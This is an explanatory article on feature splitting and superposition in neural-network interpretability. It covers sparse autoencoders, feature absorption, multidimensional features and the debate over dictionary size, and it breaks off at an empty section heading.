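# Feature splitting and superposition in neural network interpretability

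## Superposition, sparse dictionaries and what feature splitting is

Feature splitting is a pattern that appears when researchers try to list what a neural network represents. They fit a large dictionary of directions to the network's internal activity, and many of the entries seem to stand for something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When they fit a larger dictionary, an entry that covered a broad topic is often replaced by several entries for narrower versions of it. The pattern is awkward for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Researchers want a list of the network's own parts, but the list they get depends on the length they chose for it.

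### Activations, weights and single neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the numbers in the matrices, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are called activations, and they change with the input.

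A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Each entry of the activation vector inside the MLP is called a neuron.

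One way to study a neural network is to look at what makes each neuron respond. This works for some neurons in image networks, which respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study of a tiny language model at the AI company Anthropic, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things like this.

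The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though researchers disagree about the exact definition.) If there are more directions than neurons, most neurons will contribute to several.

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition by itself. In a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations that never coincide, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two options, and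 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the mixed neuron, even though the model has no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an even simpler case, in which two features lie on perpendicular directions that are both turned 45 degrees away from the neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap. Superposition is a claim about the angles between directions, so testing for it requires examining those angles.

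### Three features in a plane

If each feature has a direction in the space of activations, the activation on a given input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The inner product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. For two vectors of length one, the inner product is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Features at right angles don't affect one another's readings, but a space has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions.

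Now take a layer with two dimensions, which is a plane, and three features. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Every pair has an inner product of −0.5, so an active feature also shows up, at minus half its strength, in the readings of the other two. Apply a ReLU and those negative readings vanish. Some cases:

| Strengths of the three features | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
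|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, whatever its strength. When two are active, the readings are too low, and a weak feature can go undetected if the other is strong. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

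How well this overlapping arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 3% of inputs have any active feature, and only about one in a hundred of those has two or more. The alternative is to keep two features at right angles and drop the third, which loses the third every time it occurs. If each feature were active half the time, more than half of the inputs with any active feature would have two or more, and the overlapping arrangement would look much worse. Researchers call features sparse when few of them are active on any one input, and superposition is tolerable only when features are sparse.

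### The toy model of superposition

The idea in its present form comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They made artificial inputs x with n entries, each entry being one feature. An entry was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their network squeezed x into a shorter vector of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tried to rebuild the original:

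x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a learned constant vector. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, weighting some features more heavily than others.

When trained without the ReLU, the same network kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the inputs were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were common, but as they became rarer, it began to store extra features in directions that were not all perpendicular. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon.

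Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the reduction in loss from representing another feature and the increase from overlap between features. In the network without a ReLU, the increase always outweighs the reduction once the dimensions are full. To see how the ReLU changes this, one can split the total loss by the number of active features in the input. When S is close to 1, the part from inputs with exactly one active feature matters most, and there a negative overlap adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative b lets the network discard small positive overlaps as well. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle from the worked case above.

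They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. In the triangle, that gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values: one half for pairs that point in opposite directions, two thirds for triangles, and two fifths for pentagons. They suspected that some of this regularity was peculiar to the toy model.

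"Toy Models of Superposition" studied a network whose features the experimenters all knew beforehand, so they could check how the network stored each one. The paper did not claim to have invented superposition, which earlier interpretability papers had considered. The idea is close to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so for real networks superposition remains a hypothesis about features that researchers still have to find.

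### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold its features in superposition, researchers need a method that returns more directions than the layer has dimensions. Older tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, return at most one per dimension. The usual choice is now the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on activations they have recorded from the network under study. Given an activation x, its encoder computes

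f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

and its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Df + c

The matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c all come from training. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Latent i has a direction, which is column dᵢ of D, and an activation strength on the input at hand, which is the number fᵢ. Training looks for the values that make this quantity small on average:

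‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active latents, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. Training keeps every column of D at length one; otherwise it could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Some later designs control that number more directly, for example by keeping only the few strongest latents.

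Many papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, call latents "features". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms because the method has to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the network.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem. They preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large amounts of data and partly because it is weaker. A stronger algorithm might extract information that the network itself cannot read from its activations, whereas an SAE does roughly the same kind of arithmetic as an MLP.

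The dictionary's training objective doesn't take into account what the network does with the activation afterwards, so the latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text and have no bearing on how the network works. *Towards Monosemanticity* raises this problem and tests for it with ablation, which means removing a part, fully or partly, to see whether the output changes. The test subtracts a latent's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation at every token in a passage, runs the rest of the network and records how the predictions change. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active. Ablating it made the network worse at predicting Arabic-script text. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the network, though the latent was chosen because it was easy to analyse. It is much weaker evidence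 that the latent is the right unit, because removing a direction would do similar damage if the direction were a blend of several things the network treats separately.

Two common relatives of the SAE are the transcoder and the cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing a vector, it learns to imitate an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace the steps behind a model's answers. As with the SAE, researchers fix the number of latents in both before training.

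### The first report of feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained a series of SAEs on it with the same λ, increasing the number of latents from 512 to 4,096, then 16,384, and so on up to 131,072, or 256 per neuron.

The most detailed example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is base64, which writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered those tokens. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. They predicted similar continuations, except that the digit latent gave far less weight to another digit. The paper attributes this to how the model's text was split into tokens. Two adjacent digits would have formed a single token, so after a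 token with one digit the next character is almost never a digit.

The remaining latent responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text. This pattern was not obvious at first. The clue was that the latent responded particularly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more than three latents for base64.

They called this pattern feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, one broad latent splits into several narrower ones. The narrower latents point in similar directions, so the base64 latents form a tight cluster on a map of latents from all the dictionaries. Latents for ordinary words split too. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one had a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which favoured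 "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so their relationships did not form a strict tree.

Nobody was looking for a latent that picks out base64 with readable text inside, so its appearance suggests that a larger dictionary can reveal distinctions the smaller one blurred. The latents for "the" also support this, because they lead to different predictions as well as firing in different contexts. But technical writing has many subfields, and a large dictionary could keep dividing "the" among them until it runs out of latents.

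"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) conjectured that the network has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary captures the clusters while a large one captures their members. The size of the dictionary would then set the level of detail, and getting it exactly right would matter little. But the paper also allowed that some features might form continuous families, in which case finding the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed.

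Similar splits have since turned up in much larger models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They thought this kind of split did little harm, since both latents were easy to identify. They were more concerned about a related problem called feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific one has taken over its direction.

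### Choosing the number of latents

Without superposition, the width of a layer would limit the number of features, since a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. Superposition removes this limit without providing another. Researchers therefore have to choose the size of the dictionary, and Shi and colleagues stress that this size is distinct from the number of features in the network, which is unknown.

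Researchers train dictionaries of very different sizes. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that these have roughly 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension, based on a guess about the model's undisclosed width. According to Shi and colleagues, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were ever active, so the size of even the largest of these dictionaries is not a count of the model's features.

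Smaller projects also have to choose a dictionary size. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the width of the layer. The smallest gave broad, mixed latents, while the largest encouraged splitting and left many latents that never fired. The study settled on 16, which is a sensible compromise but doesn't show how many features the network has.

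There is some evidence that the number of features can stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tests this on a network with 64 hidden neurons and an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With the penalty strength λ at 0.1 or above, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01 it kept rising at every size tested, and with λ at 10 the features disappeared. The plateau is encouraging, but it comes from a very small network whose task the experimenters understood in advance. Relying on it also shifts part of the researcher's choice from the number of latents to the strength of the penalty.

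Some researchers have concluded that activations are the wrong thing to decompose. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed decomposing the network's weights instead, partly because sparse dictionaries did not seem to find a canonical set of units. Either approach has to address the difficulty that Bricken and colleagues ran into. The width of the layer no longer determines how many latents there should be, so researchers have to choose the number, and different choices produce different latents. If one dictionary has a single latent for base64 and a larger one has three, it is unclear which, if either, has found the parts that the network uses.

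## Why a sparse dictionary splits features

A larger dictionary tends to split the single base64 latent into several rather than use its extra entries for something else. This is because the training objective contains only the reconstruction error and the penalty on total strength, and neither term measures how well the latents match the network's features. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the one with less total strength, even if the other matches the network's features exactly. Splitting lowers that total when one feature always occurs with another, when a feature takes up several dimensions, or when certain features often occur together.

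### A specific feature that implies a general one

Suppose a network has one feature for tokens that start with "S" and another for the word "short". Whenever the "short" feature is present, the "starts with S" feature is too. Researchers call this a hierarchy, with the general feature as the parent and the specific one as the child. Let the parent and child directions be perpendicular unit vectors p and q, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. The activation for "short" is then p + q.

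A dictionary with one latent along p and another along q rebuilds this activation exactly. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and their strengths add up to 2, a sum called L1. A single latent along p + q also rebuilds the activation exactly. The vector p + q has length √2 and dictionary directions have length one, so the merged latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Merging therefore halves L0 and cuts L1 from 2 to about 1.41.

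The saving depends on the parent's latent being inactive when the child is present, which requires only a negative weight in the encoder. If the parent's latent takes the dot product of the activation with p − q instead of p, the result is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child is also present.

The same arithmetic explains splitting. Suppose a parent feature p has two equally common children, q₁ and q₂, and exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. All three directions are at right angles to each other. The table compares three dictionaries for this case.

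| Dictionary | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, along the average activation | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Two latents, along p + q₁ and p + q₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Three latents, along p, q₁ and q₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The single latent in the first row lies close to the parent, with an inner product of 0.82 with p. With room for two latents, two narrower ones replace the broad one. They point in similar directions, with an inner product of 0.5, much like the base64 latents. Room for a third latent does not bring the parent back, because the three-latent dictionary has a higher sparsity penalty than the two-latent dictionary and reconstructs no better, even though it is the only one that lists the network's features.

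If the parent sometimes occurs without either child, the dictionary still needs a latent along p for those inputs. That latent looks like a detector for the parent but does not fire when a child is present, which is feature absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives formal models of splitting and absorption. In its model of splitting, the narrower latents all keep the original direction and divide the inputs among themselves. In its model of absorption, the absorbing latent points in a new direction because it carries both the specific feature and the general one. The split in the first model changes neither L0 nor L1, so the sparsity penalty does not favor it. In the table, splitting has an advantage because each child adds its own direction.

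### Absorption in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 each occurred on 5%. Each activation was the sum of the directions of the features present, all with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations.

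When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one with its own latent. The team then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, though still on 5% of inputs. After training on these data, the latent for feature 0 still had the right direction, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1. The latents for features 2 and 3 were as good as before. Feature 1 accompanies a fifth of the occurrences of feature 0, so anyone using the latent for feature 0 to detect that feature would miss a fifth of its occurrences.

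Four perpendicular directions fit into 50 dimensions, so this model has no superposition. The dictionary was also the right size, with exactly one latent per feature. The two runs differed only in which features occurred together. A sparsity objective and a hierarchy in the data can therefore cause absorption on their own.

Real features vary in strength, and their hierarchies have exceptions. When the strength of feature 0 varied, its latent still fired alongside feature 1, but weakly. It reached 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when feature 0 fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A merged latent fixes the ratio between parent and child, so the parent's own latent makes up any difference. Partial absorption also appeared when feature 0 was absent from 5% of the occurrences of feature 1. The latent for feature 0 then fired at 0.67 instead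 of 1 when both were present.

The parent and child showed the same pattern without the L1 penalty. This version had 12 features and used an SAE that keeps only the strongest latents, two per input on average. Merging the parent and child frees one of the two places for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error.

The paper also proves that more absorption always means a smaller penalty within a family of dictionaries that runs from no absorption to full absorption. The parent's latent reads the activation along p − δq, and the child's latent writes q + δp, where δ runs from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and when both features are present, the total strength is 2 − δ. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one. If its length is held at one, the total becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ increases, from 2 to 1.41. Because the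 proof only compares dictionaries within this family, the evidence that training leads to full absorption has to come from the experiments.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general result. The analysis assumes that each input gets the best possible latent strengths, without an encoder to compute them, but assumes nothing about how the data arose. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is also active. In the formula above, a small δ lowers the parent's strength by δ but raises the child's by only about δ²/2, so tilting the child's direction slightly towards the parent always improves the dictionary.

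An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain one latent for base64 and another for "readable text in base64", whether or not the network has both features. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. Finding no general latent in a large dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

Two other papers trace the problem to the training process. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which one latent represents border collies and another represents the three other dog breeds. It proves that hierarchies create partial minima with this pattern, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty being computed separately for each input. The penalty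 is therefore no higher when different latents represent the parent feature on different inputs.

### First letters in a language model

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues chose a property that is known for every token, its first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", a task the model does well. They recorded the residual stream at the "dog" token and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction to separate, for example, tokens that start with "S" from the rest.

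They compared these probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and computed its F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. No SAE did as well as the probes. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

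A latent can have low recall because it misses specific tokens on which another latent fires instead. In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

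The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length one.) But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To find out whether the model uses that contribution, the team ablated latents one at a time and measured how far the score for the right letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model therefore gets the first letter of "short" from the small "starts with S" part of a latent that seems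 to stand for a word. The examples on which latent 6510 fires would not, on their own, reveal this gap.

The team measured ordinary splitting with k-sparse probing, which picks the k latents that work best together as a detector and trains a probe on those alone. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. With the separate latents for lowercase and capital "L", the second raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. These splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

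A split can even be an improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A split like this separates two meanings that a small dictionary had combined. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a latent that doesn't fire in some of the cases its label covers.

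The measure of absorption starts from tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the latents for that letter activate. A token counts as a case of absorption if ablation shows that one other latent has clearly the largest effect and that latent's direction has some overlap with the probe's. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, so the exact rates depend partly on judgement. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to the position of the answer.

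Even with this strict measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They tested "hundreds" (they give no exact number), including some they trained themselves on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates of absorption, so making a dictionary bigger doesn't fix the problem. This fits the toy model, because more latents mean more specific children, and each child can take over part of its parent's direction.

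First letters are an unusually clear-cut case because every word token implies its first letter. The experiments establish that absorption happens in real models and affects latents that look reliable, but they don't show how much absorption to expect for less clearly defined concepts such as deception or bias.

### Features with several dimensions

Some features seem to need more than the single direction assumed so far. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) describe how the language model Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring, in calendar order. When they moved an activation around the ring, the month names that the model predicted changed, so the network appears to use the ring. In a published SAE for the same layer, 77 latents responded selectively to month names.

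A circle of radius 1 shows why one feature can take up so many latents. Suppose every point on the circle is a possible activation. Two perpendicular axes are enough to reach any point, which takes four latents because strengths can't be negative. But most points then need two latents at once. If only one latent may be active, the dictionary has to cover the circle with directions spaced around it. With n evenly spaced directions, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/n from each. A single latent can only reach the nearest point on its own line, which leaves an error of sin(π/n). The worst error is 0.38 with 8 directions and 0.10 with 32. Adding more latents shortens the arc each one has to cover, but no finite number of latents brings the worst error to zero.

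The number of latents needed grows exponentially with dimension. For an error of at most 0.1, each latent can cover only the patch of the sphere within about six degrees of its direction, so the number of latents must be at least the sphere's area divided by the area of one patch. This gives a minimum of 32 latents for a circle, about 400 for an ordinary sphere and about 4,700 for a sphere in four dimensions. Each added dimension multiplies the number by more than ten.

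Dalili and Mahdavi prove a version of this for any number of active latents. Let the feature have d dimensions and strength t, let k be the number of latents that may be active together, and let ε be the largest error allowed. From N latents one can choose at most about Nᵏ groups of size k. Each group can rebuild any point in a flat region of k dimensions, and the share of the sphere that lies within ε of such a region shrinks in proportion to (ε/t)ᵈ⁻ᵏ. The groups must cover the sphere between them, so Nᵏ × (ε/t)ᵈ⁻ᵏ can't fall below some constant. Taking the k-th root gives

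N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on the error. With k = 1 the exponent is d − 1, which matches the count of patches. Once k reaches d, a set of d perpendicular directions rebuilds every point exactly, and nothing forces a split.

The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere. Months don't strictly meet this condition. If their only possible values were 12 fixed points, 12 latents would reconstruct all of them. The bound applies to months only to the extent that context also shifts the activation continuously.

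Even when there is room for d active latents, adding more directions can still lower the L1 penalty. On the circle, a point halfway between the two axes has a penalty of 1.41 with one latent along each axis, and 1 with a latent that points at it. This is the same reduction as in the hierarchy. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any further direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, as long as λ is not too large.

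The argument starts with the L1 penalty, which slightly shrinks the strength of every active latent and so leaves a small error along each axis. A new latent that runs diagonally between the axes can correct several of these errors at once, and the gain exceeds what the latent adds to the penalty. The proof assumes the best possible strengths for every input, and it doesn't cover SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly.

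They also tested that other kind of SAE on artificial data, where they knew the dimension of each feature. With 64 latents active per input, a 16-dimensional feature occupied about 32 latents. With 32 active, it occupied about 647, while a four-dimensional feature occupied about 8 in both cases. The jump fits the theory, but the share of variance that the SAE explained within the 16-dimensional features also fell from 93% to 47%, so many of those 647 latents were part of a poor approximation.

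### Latents for frequent combinations

A merged latent can make a dictionary's activations sparser even when the features don't form a hierarchy. The blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes a hypothetical layer with three features, of which the first two are common and often occur together. A dictionary with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could also learn latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair, and leave out feature 3. This second dictionary needs only one active latent instead of two when the pair occurs, but it can't reconstruct feature 3.

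Which dictionary is better depends on how common the pair is. Suppose the three features are perpendicular with strength 1, and feature 3 occurs by itself. If λ is 0.1, the merged latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, and leaving out feature 3 raises it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The second dictionary is better once the pair is about 16 times as common as feature 3. If λ is 0.5, a ratio of about two and a half is enough. This is also why the toy model with independent features gave a clean result, since its most common pairs occurred on only 1.25% of inputs and its rarest features on 5%.

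A dictionary with more latents than features can give every feature its own latent and still use a spare one for a pair of features that often occur together, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that a latent for a combination can give the same reconstruction with a lower L0. A commenter on the blog post described a small artificial example in which the dictionary had learned only combinations and none of the individual features.

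Till uses this to reinterpret the latents for "the" found by Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that the network has many closely related features, which a larger dictionary reveals. In Till's account, the network might instead have one feature for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and others for topology and abstract algebra. A small dictionary would have a latent for "the" in mathematics, because that combination is common. A larger one would have room for separate latents for "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. These latents would cluster because they share the direction for "the".

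Both accounts predict the clusters and the finer topics. They differ on whether the network itself represents "the" in topology as a unit, and the dictionary alone isn't enough to determine that.

At its limit, this process produces one latent per data point. To rebuild an activation exactly, the active latents need a total strength at least equal to the activation's length, just as a route with several legs is never shorter than the straight line. A latent that points straight at the activation reaches this minimum. The merged latent for p + q reached it at 1.41, and the latent for a point on the circle reached it at 1. The dictionary can therefore lower the total strength further by adding a latent for any activation it still builds from several directions. Dorrell proves that a wide enough dictionary gives every ray of data its own latent, where a ray is all the activations that point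 in the same direction. Such a dictionary would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, but it would be little more than a list of the training data.

Real SAEs probably can't go that far. Another commenter on the blog post had called the same limit "maximal feature splitting", and Till objected that a simple encoder could not achieve it. A latent fires when its reading passes a threshold, so one that responds to a short activation will also respond to a long activation in a nearby direction. Practical dictionaries are also far too small to reach the limit. Still, the limit shows that nothing in the objective makes splitting stop at the network's own features.

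Dorrell also found a sign that dictionaries depend on their training text. Real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it.

### What superposition contributes

The hierarchy, the circle and the common pair all produce extra latents even when the space has enough dimensions to represent every feature without superposition. Superposition is the reason for using a dictionary larger than the layer, but the sparsity objective and the structure of the data determine how training uses the extra latents.

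Superposition itself also creates a difficulty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines when an SAE can recover features from superposition. It assumes that features occur independently and that the directions of overlapping features form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles. Its SAE has no L1 penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. Under these conditions, an optimal solution is for the latents to copy the network's directions exactly.

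An SAE can find the right feature directions and still get the strengths wrong, as it did for the three features at 120 degrees in a plane. If those features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents have activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, two features with strengths of 1 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE gives 0.2 for the stronger one and 0 for the other. A third feature, with a strength of 0.5 and a dimension to itself, then looks like the strongest of the three.

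Cui and colleagues prove that if no two of the network's feature directions have a positive inner product, then as features become so rare that they hardly ever coincide, those directions become the only optimal solution for a dictionary of the right size. In simulations with 200 latents and a 20-dimensional layer, latents responded to fewer features on average as the features became rarer.

Language models seem fairly far from that condition. The Gemma Scope dictionary with latents 6510 and 1085 had an average of 59 latents active per input. If that even roughly matches the number of features present, inputs usually contain more than one feature. Interference may still be mild if the features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, which the theory doesn't rule out.

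Hierarchy would be a problem even if features were rare. The proof relies on inputs with two or more features becoming negligible as features get rarer, which happens when features occur independently. But a child feature never occurs without its parent. Every input that contains the word "short" also contains a word starting with "S", however rare "short" becomes, so merging the two directions still saves the same amount.

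## The view that splitting can be tolerated or repaired in activation space

Many researchers accept that sparse dictionaries split features but see no reason to give the dictionaries up. Some argue that a split latent is still useful as long as people can tell what it responds to. Others think that better training, or sorting the latents afterwards, can recombine the split features.

### Splitting as a choice of resolution

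A dictionary's size may set its level of detail, as scale does for a map. Gemma's separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" are both easy to interpret, and a researcher can combine them to study spelling or keep them separate to study capitalisation. If a small and a large dictionary are both accurate at their own level of detail, researchers don't need to decide which one is correct.

The split might even reflect how the network represents the concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that some human concepts don't correspond to a single feature. For example, a network might have separate features for capital L and lowercase L but none for the letter L in general. Two latents would then describe the network accurately, while a single latent for L would reflect only the researchers' concept.

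Defenders of activation-based methods also argue that a dictionary can be useful even when it divides things differently from the network. Suppose a network stores colour and shape separately, but the dictionary has one latent for each combination: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. A later neuron that responds to red receives the same input from both red latents and none from the blue ones, so comparing these effects shows that the neuron depends on colour and ignores shape. If red squares and red circles are the only red things, their two latents together carry the same information as a single latent for red. Defenders add that researchers are translating the network's workings into human terms anyway, and that knowing which concepts are present is valuable, especially for safety, where people need to know what a computation is about.

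Critics answer that the same defence would justify going back to single neurons. Neuron values describe the activation perfectly, and every feature direction is a combination of neurons, so neurons also contain the right information divided in the wrong way. If researchers must study later layers to learn how the pieces combine, they are doing the dictionary's job. The defence therefore depends on latents being much easier to read than neurons. Greater readability may be enough for monitoring a model for a known topic, but it is less helpful for working out how the model reaches an answer. Splitting can also greatly increase the number of latents, since a dictionary with one for every pairing of ten colours and ten shapes needs 100 latents instead of the 20 needed to represent them separately.

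Defenders add that interventions can check whether a latent matters to the network, as ablation did for the Arabic-script latent. A reliable test of this kind would also help researchers compare methods for finding features. However, passing such a test is weak evidence that the latent is the right unit, and researchers rarely know exactly what effect an intervention should have. Interventions can rule out irrelevant latents, but they are much less useful for deciding whether red should have one latent or two.

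### Gaps and blends

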